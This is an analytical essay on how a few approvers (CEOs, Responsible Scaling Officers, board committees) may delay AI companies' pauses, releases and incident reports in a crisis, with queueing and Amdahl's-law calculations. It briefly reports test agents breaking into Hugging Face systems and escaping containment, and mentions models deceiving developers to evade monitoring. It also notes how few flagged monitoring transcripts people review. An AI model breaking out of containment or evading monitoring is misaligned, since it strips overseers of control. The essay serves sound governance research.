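# Executive and board sign-off as a bottleneck on AI safety decisions in a crisis

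## Why a few approvers may limit how fast an AI company can act

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They employ many people to test those models for dangerous abilities, watch for misuse and write reports, but far fewer who can act on the findings. Releasing a model, stopping its training or telling the police about a user often needs the approval of a chief executive, a board committee or one designated safety officer. Companies have good reasons to require this approval, since the decisions are expensive and some are irreversible. But in a crisis, many of these decisions fall due at once. If the approvers are the bottleneck, hiring more analysts gives the approvers more to read without speeding up decisions.

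Sign-off is the approval without which a decision cannot take effect. An approver is a person or body whose sign-off the decision needs.

### Release, pause and escalation

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected users. Many people helped gather the safety evidence. One trial of whether the model could help with a biological attack used five teams of three, a chemical trial used ten chemists, and panels of specialists inside and outside the company tested the model for weapons knowledge. Anthropic's own experts documented the findings, colleagues commented, and the material then went to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who carries out the company's risk policy. In the system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic gave the RSO the "ultimate determination"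 of how the model changed the company's existing risk analysis. This determination is not approval to release the model, but a release would be hard to defend without it. It was also more than a formality, since Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to develop novel biological or chemical weapons but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

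A halt stops one running job or evaluation at once, while a pause stops a whole class of training, testing or deployment for a period. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to deploy. The pause came after agents under test broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff much lower in the company can order a halt. Under the monitoring rules in the same announcement, the most urgent alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. Unless these teams can establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity themselves, and the rule does not mention executives.

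In June 2025 OpenAI's automated abuse detection flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed the case, and some recommended contacting the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company. The following February the user became the prime suspect in a shooting that killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. News outlets that draw on the same Wall Street Journal investigation differ on who made the decision. The Decoder, in *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, and The Next Web (2026) attribute it to the company's management. Fortune (2026) attributes it to the group of staff, and adds that the activity did not meet OpenAI's criteria for an imminent threat. Either management refused a recommendation from staff or the recommendation never reached an approver,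 and neither account describes an approver who was slow to answer.

The harm from delay depends on the decision. Delaying a release keeps the model from the public, which safety staff may welcome. If a pause is delayed, training continues, and if an escalation is delayed, the police or the regulator don't know about the problem. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the August pause because companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. The case for faster sign-off is therefore strongest for pauses and escalations, and weak for releases unless they contain a fix.

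### The argument in steps

A serial step is one that must finish before the next can start and that people cannot divide among themselves. Most testing is not serial, because ten people can run ten evaluations at the same time. Judging the resulting file is serial, because it requires someone to read the whole file.

An approval step can be measured by its throughput, which is the number of decisions completed in a given time, and by its decision delay, which is the time from a request to the decision. A committee that clears twenty items every Friday has a respectable throughput, but it meets too late for a question that comes up on Saturday morning and needs an answer by Sunday.

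With those terms the argument runs as follows.

1. A crisis raises the number of decisions a company must take and shortens the time available for each.
2. Some of those decisions need the sign-off of particular people.
3. Those people cannot divide the attention that a decision takes, and the company cannot quickly appoint more of them.
4. Once they have no time to spare, each further matter that analysts raise joins a queue. The queue gets longer and the number of decisions made stays where it was.

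There is wide agreement that crises leave little time for decisions. Chatham House, the London policy institute, makes this point about governments and international AI rules, and urges governments to prepare agreements in advance so that they don't have to negotiate from scratch. A crisis can also multiply the decisions to be made, which is easier to see inside a company. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped a whole class of work in its research clusters, then had to review each workload individually to determine whether it could safely resume. However, OpenAI did not say who made those decisions, and if engineers did, the extra work never reached executives or the board.

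The evidence that particular people hold the decisions is firmer. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) place consequential go/no-go decisions with senior personnel such as Responsible Scaling Officers (RSOs), chief scientists, chief executives and safety committees. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve companies' safety policies, gave ten of them at least half marks for defining how they decide on development and deployment. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, at least 200 employees see each full risk report, but ordinarily only the CEO and the RSO approve it.

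The 200 can't share the work of the two, partly because a responsible approver has to understand the decision personally. An analyst can brief an approver but can't understand the decision for them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains questions for testing a decision-maker's understanding, based on an invented firm called RobotCorp. The decision-maker must explain in a paragraph why this is the best decision to take now, imagine that in six months it has proved unsafe and describe what they misjudged, and work out how new evidence would change their choice.

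Appointing more approvers is slow because it takes time from the same busy people it would relieve. At Anthropic, the CEO and the RSO propose changes to the policy that names them as approvers, and the board approves those changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. The RSO also has other duties, including reviewing major contracts, handling reports of noncompliance and interpreting the policy.

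Suppose an approver can settle four matters a day with proper care, and the company's analysts send up four. If the company doubles its analysts and each raises as many matters as before, eight arrive each day. After five days, the approver has settled twenty and another twenty are waiting. The technology firm Fujitsu describes the same effect in companies generally in a blog post, *Your company can see faster than it can act* (2026). It says that a company that buys AI to produce more recommendations but leaves its approval process alone is "increasing the arrival rate at a queue you never widened".

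Overloaded approvers can also keep up by reading less. Pistillo and colleagues argue that the volume and speed of AI-generated work force reviewers either to rubber-stamp it or to pass the review on to more AI agents. They report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, of which people review about 50. Checking logs is different from executive sign-off, but the pressure is similar. A company can therefore have no backlog of approvals and still have a problem, because its approvers sign off quickly without reviewing decisions properly.

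This version of the argument combines ideas that were developed for other purposes. Within AI safety, the closest work is by Pistillo and colleagues, who invoke Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that must run in sequence limits how much adding processors can speed it up. As AI agents take over more of AI research, they argue, the steps that people still perform become the bottlenecks. They do not call for faster sign-off, and they warn that competitive pressure will push companies to hand those decisions to AI agents as well, possibly to agents whose goals differ from what their developers intended. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that control requires identifiable people with the information, authority, independence and time to exercise it. By that definition, an approver who has the authority but lacks the time does not have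 control.

Amdahl's law also supports a weaker conclusion than the queue argument does. It shows that if sign-off takes two days of a five-day process, adding analysts cannot bring the total below two days, but it does not show that adding them does harm. Extra analysts do harm only when they raise new matters for the same approver instead of finishing the existing ones sooner. Most of the disagreement about the claim is about which of these a new analyst will do.

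Brooks's law, from Frederick Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later, chiefly because existing staff must train the newcomers and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with. Approvers could still limit how fast a company acts even if new analysts arrived fully trained and needed no coordination, because the approvers would have no more hours in the day. The delay Brooks described also eases as newcomers learn the work, while an approver's calendar stays as full as it was.

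### Three versions of the claim

The strong version of this claim, that extra analysts never help, is probably false. It would gain support if approvers took just as long over a decision however well staff had prepared it, and if decision delay held steady or rose every time the company added analysts. But a single clear exception would refute it, and exceptions should be easy to find. For example, an analyst who notices that three open questions are really one saves the approver two decisions. The strong version also fails wherever approvers have spare time, because the delay then comes from preparing the file.

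On the moderate version, analysts help only if their work reduces what approvers must do. They might merge duplicate requests, settle a dispute over facts before it reaches the approvers, or replace five memos with one recommendation that has the dissent attached. Evidence for this version would come from comparing two kinds of hiring when approvers are busy. If this is right, adding people who find problems lengthens the waiting list, while adding people who prepare decisions shortens the delay by reducing the hours approvers spend on each decision.

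This claim is the most plausible of the three, but it can easily be made true by definition, because someone can always say afterwards that a team that helped must have reduced the approvers' work. To test it, a company has to record how many hours approvers spend on each decision before the new staff arrive.

The moderate version also overlooks prioritization. A company that finds forty problems and settles the twenty most serious may be safer than one that finds only twenty and settles them all, even though both settle the same number. As long as someone ranks the problems by seriousness, a company still has reason to look for more when its approvers already have more than they can settle.

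One objection is that approvers are not the limit, and that the time goes into detecting the problem, gathering evidence or carrying out the decision. Dated records would support this if matters reached the approver late and left quickly, or if weeks of engineering followed a prompt decision. OpenAI's record in 2026 offers some support. Its engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its wider significance only in a July audit, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. In August the company took only days to conclude from test results that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its Astra model. It published that conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Its largest training run then stayed on hold until 28 August while staff put new security requirements in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Little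 of this time seems to have been spent waiting for approval. However, companies announce when they made a decision but seldom when someone first asked for it, so an outsider can easily mistake time spent waiting for approval for time spent gathering evidence.

An approver may also hold up a decision for reasons unrelated to workload. The online essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who thinks that a list of about 40 measures, none of them especially hard, would probably remove much of the risk from misaligned AI. He has become far more pessimistic about how many of them AI companies have the "time/appetite" to carry out. Taking work off an approver shortens delays caused by a lack of time, but it doesn't help if the approver lacks the appetite to act. If OpenAI's management did refuse to contact the police about the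 Tumbler Ridge suspect, a quicker approval process would have led to the same refusal sooner.

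## Finding out who must approve each decision

When staff request a decision and get no answer, they cannot easily tell whether the approver is too busy or unwilling to decide. They may not even know who the approver is, because the rules on who decides what can be spread across a safety policy, a legal compliance document, board resolutions and, at OpenAI, agreements with two state attorneys general.

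Each kind of decision needs its own approval path, which records who proposes the action, who advises on it, who must approve it, who only hears about it afterwards, how long the approvers have, and who stands in when one of them is away. Advisers and approvers are easy to confuse. A company can go ahead without hearing from an adviser, so listing a ten-person advisory group among the approvers will lead someone to work on the advisers' availability instead of the approvers'.

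The map should also show whether a decision needs every approver or only one. Suppose the company has a 90 per cent chance of reaching each approver on a given evening, and their absences are unrelated. If two people must both approve, the chance of reaching both is 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9), and if four must approve, the chance of reaching all four is 66 per cent. If either of two people can approve, the chance of reaching at least one is 99 per cent. In practice, executives travel to the same events and take the same holidays, so a stand-in who is often away at the same times helps less than these figures suggest.

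If the deadline column is blank, there is usually no default either, so the current situation continues until someone decides.

### Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since 8 July 2026, most approvals are tied to the risk report. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering the dangers of all its public models and its riskier internal ones. After staff and usually some trusted outsiders have commented on a draft, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the training and release plans that depend on it can go ahead. They "promptly" report the decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which do not have to approve it.

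The board and the Trust must also approve when the case for going ahead depends largely on marginal risk, meaning the danger Anthropic's models add to the danger other companies' models already pose. This raises the number of required approvers from two to four. Anthropic is most likely to make this argument just after a rival has released something dangerous, so it needs more approvals when the pressure to move quickly is greatest. This may be intentional, since "others are doing it anyway" is an easy argument to abuse. The policy does not specify who judges whether marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision. The RSO interprets the policy, so the RSO probably decides whether the board and the Trust must approve.

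Many models are released between risk reports. For these, the policy makes the RSO responsible for approving "relevant" development and deployment decisions, but it doesn't define "relevant" or state whether the CEO must also approve. On a strict reading, the RSO's approval alone is enough.

The policy sets several deadlines, but none for the approvers, including the CEO and the RSO. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly. When a report goes to outside reviewers, they must receive it within a week of when the board and the Trust do, and they have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the outside review finished before the board and the Trust begin theirs, and may make this a requirement. That could add a month to the four-approver path.

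The policy also doesn't name a stand-in for either approver, even for when the RSO is ill or on a long flight. Anthropic did plan for misconduct by the RSO. Staff can report breaches of the policy to an executive outside the RSO's reporting line, and a board member receives any complaint about the RSO's own conduct. The company may have a private arrangement for absences, but an employee with an urgent question at night would need to know about it. In October 2024 Anthropic also gave the RSO role to Jared Kaplan, who already had a demanding job as chief science officer.

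The rules are vaguest about pauses. According to Anthropic's published history of the policy (2026), an April revision clarified that the company remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit. The policy does not specify who can order or end a pause.

Anthropic has removed a board approval before. In October 2024, it stopped asking the board to approve evaluations in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often for this to be practical. This was part of a wider move from fixed thresholds to judging the whole case.

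Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on 19 November 2026. Version 3.4 of the policy is four months older than the listing and makes no provision for it, so the listing alone does not change who must approve decisions. Changing the approvers would take a new version, which Anthropic has promised to publish by the day it takes effect. However, the listing subjects Anthropic to a 2023 US Securities and Exchange Commission rule that gives listed companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after judging it material to investors. The theft of a model could trigger this deadline, and someone senior would have to judge whether it was material.

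### OpenAI

OpenAI's approval path is harder to trace because several documents of different dates overlap. The oldest still in use is the *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025. Under it, staff send the Safety Advisory Group one report on what a model can do and another on the planned safeguards. The group is an internal panel whose members the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms. It can recommend release, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest changes.

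At OpenAI, the CEO "or a person designated by them" makes the decision. The Safety Advisory Group only advises. Leadership can decide without its participation, and OpenAI says explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster".

OpenAI's framework lets the CEO designate someone else, so it has a written way to cover an absence, which Anthropic's policy lacks. The framework does not identify that person or specify whether the CEO must choose one before an emergency. It also has a fast track for risks that develop quickly, in which the group handles a report urgently and its chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership. It sets no time limit for either step.

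The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has more power than the framework suggests. The 2025 text lets the committee review decisions and the board reverse them, but a decision can take effect without waiting for either. In October 2025, OpenAI restructured into a public benefit corporation overseen by its nonprofit foundation, on conditions negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. According to the news agency UNB, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, said the agreements confirmed its authority to delay or block releases until safety measures are in place. If OpenAI needs the committee's agreement before a release, it has another approver to wait for.

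The full scope of this authority is not public. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns on OpenAI's restructuring, describes it as an approval right over the company's actions "relating to safety and security". It points out that OpenAI has never published how it interprets those words and has not updated the framework to include the committee's new power. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee must approve only releases or also a decision to restart a training run after an accident.

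UNB reported that Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever used its authority, but he later testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had twice formally requested a model's delay. He added that "many other times" the committee's questions or requests for data before the final review had ended up delaying a model. A log of formal decisions would miss these informal delays. The committee's members all serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Not For Private Gain also could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the containment failures that preceded the Hugging Face break-in.

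OpenAI has been changing its approval path since August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was replacing a framework that mostly dated from December 2023. Accounts also differ on who prepares the evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI maintains that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In September the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the Safety and Security Committee. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he offered the committee "expertise and assistance", which should help a part-time committee even if it doesn't speed up decisions.

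The number of decisions is rising too. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that the company should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* required one review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before public release. If the same few people approve all of these, each model now needs their approval at least three times. But if research managers approve the earlier ones, the workload of executives and the board hardly changes. Anyone mapping OpenAI's approval process today should first ask who approves each step.

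Insiders and published documents do not always list the same bodies. In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, addressed their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the bodies they regarded as responsible for overseeing safety: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the May 2026 document that explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, does not mention the Mission Advisory Council. It gives oversight of European risks to another body, the board of an Irish subsidiary.

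A developer does not need any government's approval to release a model. The US government's review of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its launch was voluntary and expressly not a clearance, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). The European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

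Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) calls for a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, a test result that warns of a dangerous ability. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" then approve the plan. The framework gives three examples, joined by "and/or": the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. A plan could therefore need approval from one, two or all three. An engineer with an urgent plan would first have to find out which councils to ask, which would delay the start of any review. Google DeepMind revised the framework in September 2025, so a current list of approvers should start by checking these names.

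Google DeepMind says it "aims" to share information with the authorities if one of its models poses an unmitigated risk to public safety. It does not say who would make the decision to share it, or how soon.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) has "a leadership team" decide whether to approve a release, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. It does not name the team's members or specify whether one of them can decide alone or all must agree. In an emergency, a team works much faster if any member can approve than if all must agree.

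xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026, took a different approach in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. It set numerical conditions for release, including a limit on how often its model may answer certain dangerous questions, and assigned responsibility for each main risk to a "risk owner". It also undertook to shut a system down temporarily if leaving it running would materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophe. The framework leaves open whether a risk owner can order that shutdown or must first ask someone more senior.

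### Counting the approvals

The table counts each board or committee as one approver. The last column covers only what the published documents omit, though a company may have private rules that fill those gaps.

| Company and date of document | Decision | Required approvers | Number | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Ordinary risk report and the plans that depend on it | CEO and RSO | 2 | Stand-ins, time limit |
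| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk report that relies largely on marginal risk | CEO, RSO, board and Trust | 4 | Stand-ins, time limit |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Release between risk reports | RSO, possibly also CEO | 1 or 2 | Which releases count as "relevant" |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Pause | Not stated | Unknown | Who can order or end one |
| OpenAI, April 2025, with the October 2025 agreements | Release | CEO or designated person, then the Safety and Security Committee if its approval is required | 1 or 2 | Scope of the committee's right, time limit |
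| OpenAI, April 2025, with the October 2025 agreements | Pause or restart of training | CEO or designated person, on a broad reading | 1 or 2 | Whether the committee must approve |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Report of an incident to a regulator | Not stated | Unknown | Who decides that the law requires a report |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Response plan for a model that reaches an alert threshold | One or more of three councils | 1 to 3 | Which council, time limit |
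| Meta, February 2025 | Release | A leadership team | 1 | Members, voting rule, time limit |
| xAI, August 2025 | Release | Not stated | Unknown | Who confirms that the model meets the conditions |

These numbers are small, and only one path clearly needs more than three approvals. If sign-off is slow at these companies, the more likely causes are how busy each approver is and how often a file goes back for more work. The companies describe releases in much more detail than pauses and reports to the authorities, where delay does the most harm. This may be because the frameworks grew out of promises about which models a company would release, and such promises don't require a rule for who handles urgent decisions outside working hours.

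### Legal deadlines for reporting incidents

The law sets a deadline for one kind of escalation where the companies set none. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the developer of a frontier model 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include losing control of a model, if this causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

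New York's RAISE Act is due to apply from 1 January 2027. When the governor signed it in December 2025, her office said it gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. The first report can be brief, but the company must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Meta declined to sign the code, but the EU's AI Act still requires it to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

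These clocks start at different moments, which matters if an approver is slow. Waiting for sign-off uses up some of the time allowed if the clock starts at discovery, but if it starts at a determination, a company could in principle gain time by delaying that determination. New York's legislators anticipated this in the bill they passed in June 2025, which also started the clock once a developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had happened.

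The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the steps that could take up time at OpenAI before it reports an incident. Staff first assess whether an event counts as a safety incident and how severe it is. Response teams contain it and investigate its cause and scope. OpenAI then analyses whether the law requires a report, gathers the relevant information from the investigation, and reports "within the required deadlines". The framework does not list those deadlines or name the person who decides that an incident is reportable. If that person waits for a finished investigation, OpenAI will rarely be able to report within two days. A useful map of who approves what therefore works backwards from the shortest deadline that could apply. If a report is due on Sunday evening and takes half a day to write, the decision to send it has to come by Sunday morning, so a committee that next meets on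 Wednesday cannot approve it.

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI could choose whether to tell the police, and only the company's own rules determined who made that choice and how quickly. SB 53's deadlines were not yet in force in June 2025, and they would not have applied anyway, because the law's definition of a critical incident does not cover a user who describes violence to a chatbot.

### The 2022 test in India

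A written approval path shows who should approve a decision, but people sometimes act without asking. In 2022 OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, had a joint Deployment Safety Board meant to approve major releases of their models. Late that year Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. In June 2024 the New York Times reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the test had used an unreleased version of GPT-4 without the safety board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had involved OpenAI's models. It then confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

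OpenAI's directors did not hear about the test through any official channel. Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) reports that a director learned of it from an employee, not from Sam Altman, the chief executive, whom the board briefly removed the following year.

The decision formally required the joint board's approval, but the people at Microsoft who controlled Bing could proceed without it. Nobody asked for sign-off, so there was no wait. Anyone who measured the board's speed from its own records would have missed this decision and might have concluded that the board was coping well. If teams avoid a board because it is slow, its queue also gets shorter, which makes it look faster than it would be if everyone followed the rules.

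It is unclear from the public accounts why Microsoft went ahead. Its staff may have thought a small test too minor for the board, found the board too slow, or not known that the rule applied to them. A faster board would have helped only if the staff had thought it too slow.

To catch such gaps, someone inside a company can take its last ten or so releases, pauses and incident reports and look for the dated message in which each required approver agreed. They should choose the cases from records of what happened, such as server logs and launch announcements, because the approvers' files contain only the requests that reached them. Where a message is missing, they should find out who was able to act without it. The map should list those people in a separate column, since in India the people who could switch the model on worked for a different company from the one that built it.

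## Calculating whether approval is the limiting step

A company may know who must approve a pause without knowing whether approval is what delays the pause. It can use Amdahl's law to find out for a single decision that requires a fixed amount of work. When many decisions compete for the same approver, it also needs a queueing formula.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a decision about a dangerous model needs 60 hours of analysis and then 12 hours of an approver's time. Only the analysis can be divided among several people. The decision takes 72 hours with one analyst and 18 hours with ten, who finish the analysis in six. With n analysts it takes 60/n + 12 hours, so the total never falls below 12 hours however many analysts the company hires.

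Each new analyst also saves less time than the one before. Going from ten analysts to twenty saves three hours, while halving the approver's 12 hours would save six. In this example, doubling the analysts saves more time than halving the approver's hours if the company has fewer than five analysts. The two save the same time at five, and above that, halving the approver's hours saves more.

The law is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40 per cent of the instructions a computer executed were housekeeping, such as organising data, and that these apparently had to run in sequence. He thought special equipment might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Housekeeping alone would therefore limit a machine to five to seven times its sequential speed, and he called effort on parallel processing "wasted" unless sequential processing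 improved by nearly as much. By the same reasoning, a company that hires more analysts needs to free approvers' time at about the same rate.

The formula overestimates how much large teams speed up work, because it ignores coordination. Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware of one and do only 1.8 times the work, since each would sometimes have to wait for the other. Ten analysts would likewise need more than six hours to finish 60 hours of work.

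It also assumes that the job stays the same size, but larger teams often investigate more instead of finishing sooner. If ten analysts produce a longer file that takes 18 hours to judge, the total is 24 hours, the same as for five analysts with the original 12-hour file.

These are working hours. Ten full-time analysts would finish their six hours on the first day, but an approver who can spare two hours a day would need six days for the other 12 hours.

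### One approver and many requests

The simplest model of a queue has one approver, who handles requests one at a time in the order they arrive. Requests arrive at random and independently of each other, at a steady average rate. Decision times also vary at random, with many short ones and a few long ones. Nobody withdraws a request, and the queue can grow to any length.

If the approver can handle 4 requests a day, the average time from request to decision, in days, is

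1 / (4 − requests arriving per day)

This includes the time the approver spends on the request itself. Utilisation, the share of an approver's available time taken by decisions, is the number of arrivals divided by four.

| Requests per day | Utilisation | Average time to a decision | Average number of open requests | Share that take more than two days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 45% | 0.45 days | 0.8 | 1% |
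| 3 | 75% | 1 day | 3 | 14% |
| 3.6 | 90% | 2.5 days | 9 | 45% |
| 3.9 | 97.5% | 10 days | 39 | 82% |
| 4 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | Approaches 100% |

When requests rise from 3 to 3.9 a day, the workload rises by 30 per cent and the delay rises tenfold. If four requests a day came at regular intervals and each took exactly a quarter of a day, there would be no queue. But when requests arrive at random, the approver has nothing to do on some mornings and cannot save those hours for a busy afternoon. The less spare time the approver has, the longer it takes to clear the backlog after each busy spell.

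When an approver is already near capacity, a little extra work makes delays much longer. If new analysts raise three more matters every ten days, an approver's load rises from 3.6 requests a day to 3.9, and the average delay rises from 2.5 days to ten. The last column of the table is relevant to legal deadlines, such as the two-day limit in the EU's code. Even at 75 per cent utilisation, about one request in seven takes more than two days.

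These are long-run averages, and most crises end before the queue reaches them. At 3.9 requests a day, an approver starting with no backlog would take years to build up an average delay of ten days. For a short crisis, counting the backlog directly works better, as with the approver who received eight matters a day for five days and had twenty left. If arrivals then fall to three a day, the backlog shrinks by only one request a day and takes twenty days to clear. An approver who normally receives two a day would need ten days.

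Real requests also violate the model's assumptions. One incident tends to produce several requests at once, which makes delays longer than the formula predicts. But approvers don't handle everything in order. Suppose that 0.6 of the 3.6 daily requests are urgent and the approver drops other work for them. Urgent requests then take about 0.3 days on average, while the rest take 2.9 days instead of 2.5. This takes no extra approver time, but someone has to know which requests are urgent, and the benefit disappears if nearly all requests are urgent.

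Decisions also take longer when one approver can't decide alone. Suppose two approvers can each handle 4 requests a day, and 3.6 requests arrive each day. If either can approve a request, the average time to a decision is about 0.31 days. If both must approve it, one after the other, the average is five days.

### Boards that meet on fixed dates

A board that meets every two weeks handles requests in batches. If requests arrive evenly, they wait seven days on average and fourteen at most. The number of items on the agenda doesn't affect the wait, provided the board gets through them all.

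If members need their papers five days before the meeting, the average wait rises to 12 days, because a request that misses the deadline has to wait for the next meeting. If the board also postpones one item in ten to the following meeting, the average rises by another 1.4 days.

When approvals happen at fixed meetings, extra analysts save time only if they get the file ready for an earlier meeting. Finishing two days sooner usually saves nothing, because the file still waits for the same meeting. About one time in seven, the file is ready one meeting earlier, which saves two weeks.

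Speeding up earlier approvers also helps less when the board is slow. A matter that spends 2.5 days with a safety officer and then goes to a fortnightly board takes 9.5 days on average. If the safety officer had no queue, it would still take more than seven days. Weekly board meetings would shorten the average by 3.5 days, and an emergency meeting could remove nearly all of the wait for the board if enough members could attend.

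### When analysts shorten the queue

The same formula shows how more analysts can help, even if the approver's speed and hours stay the same. If the analysts settle or merge half of the 3.6 daily requests before these reach the approver, arrivals fall to 1.8 a day and the average time to a decision falls from 2.5 days to about 0.45.

Merging helps less than settling, because the approver still has to judge the combined file. If analysts merge requests in pairs and each pair takes twice as long to judge as a single request, the approver can handle only two pairs a day. With 1.8 pairs arriving each day, the average delay is five days, longer than before. Merging reduces the delay only if judging a pair takes less than about 1.8 times as long as judging a single request. Two requests that depend on the same disputed test result would easily meet that condition, unlike two unrelated requests.

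Better preparation also helps. If clearer files cut the work on each decision by a fifth, the approver can handle five requests a day instead of four, and the delay at 3.6 requests a day falls by nearly three quarters, from 2.5 days to 0.7.

The approver's workload includes repeat reviews of files sent back for more work. If 2.7 new requests arrive each day and the approver sends the file back after a quarter of all reviews, the approver has 3.6 reviews to do each day. A request then spends about 3.3 days with the approver over all its visits, not counting the time analysts spend revising it. If analysts reduce the share of reviews that end in a return to a tenth, that time falls to 1.1 days.

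This supports the moderate version of the claim and shows how much the delay can depend on the job a new analyst does. At 3.6 requests a day, an analyst who raises a new matter every three or four days can quadruple the 2.5-day delay, while one who settles a matter at the same rate cuts it to about 1.4 days.

### Radner's limit on dividing the work

The calculations so far assume that one person does all the work of each approval. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993), the economist Roy Radner asked how much faster an organisation could decide if its managers also divided the work of judging. He treated managers as information processors with limited capacity, and measured an organisation by the number of managers it needed and the delay between receiving information and carrying out the decision.

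His model fits tasks such as choosing the best of many projects, where managers can compare the projects in any order and then combine their results. Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, describe the fastest procedure. The managers first share out the projects equally, and each works through a pile, one project per unit of time, until only the best remains. They then form pairs. One manager in each pair hands over a winner, and the other compares it with their own. Each round halves the number of managers still working, until one of them holds the final choice. With N projects and P managers, this takes

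N/P + log₂ P

units of time, where log₂ P is the number of times P can be halved before it reaches one.

With 64 projects, one manager takes 64 units of time, eight managers take 11 and thirty-two take seven. Sixty-four managers also take seven, because the extra time spent combining results cancels the time saved on reading. Even with unlimited managers, the delay keeps growing as the problem gets bigger, which *Bounded Rationality, Indeterminacy, and the Theory of the Firm* (Radner, 1996) calls the "iron law of delay". But the delay grows slowly. Doubling the projects to 128 raises the minimum from seven units to eight.

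Delay grows much faster when everyone reports to one person. Schulte and Grüner also give times for a flat organisation, in which a single top manager compares all the analysts' results. The same 64 projects take 16 units of time with eight analysts, 20 with sixteen and 34 with thirty-two. The extra analysts slow the decision, even though they raise no new matters, because each gives the top manager one more result to read. In the fastest arrangement, the top manager of a group of thirty-two hears directly from only five people. Schulte and Grüner found that this arrangement also led to better choices than the flat organisation when managers sometimes made mistakes.

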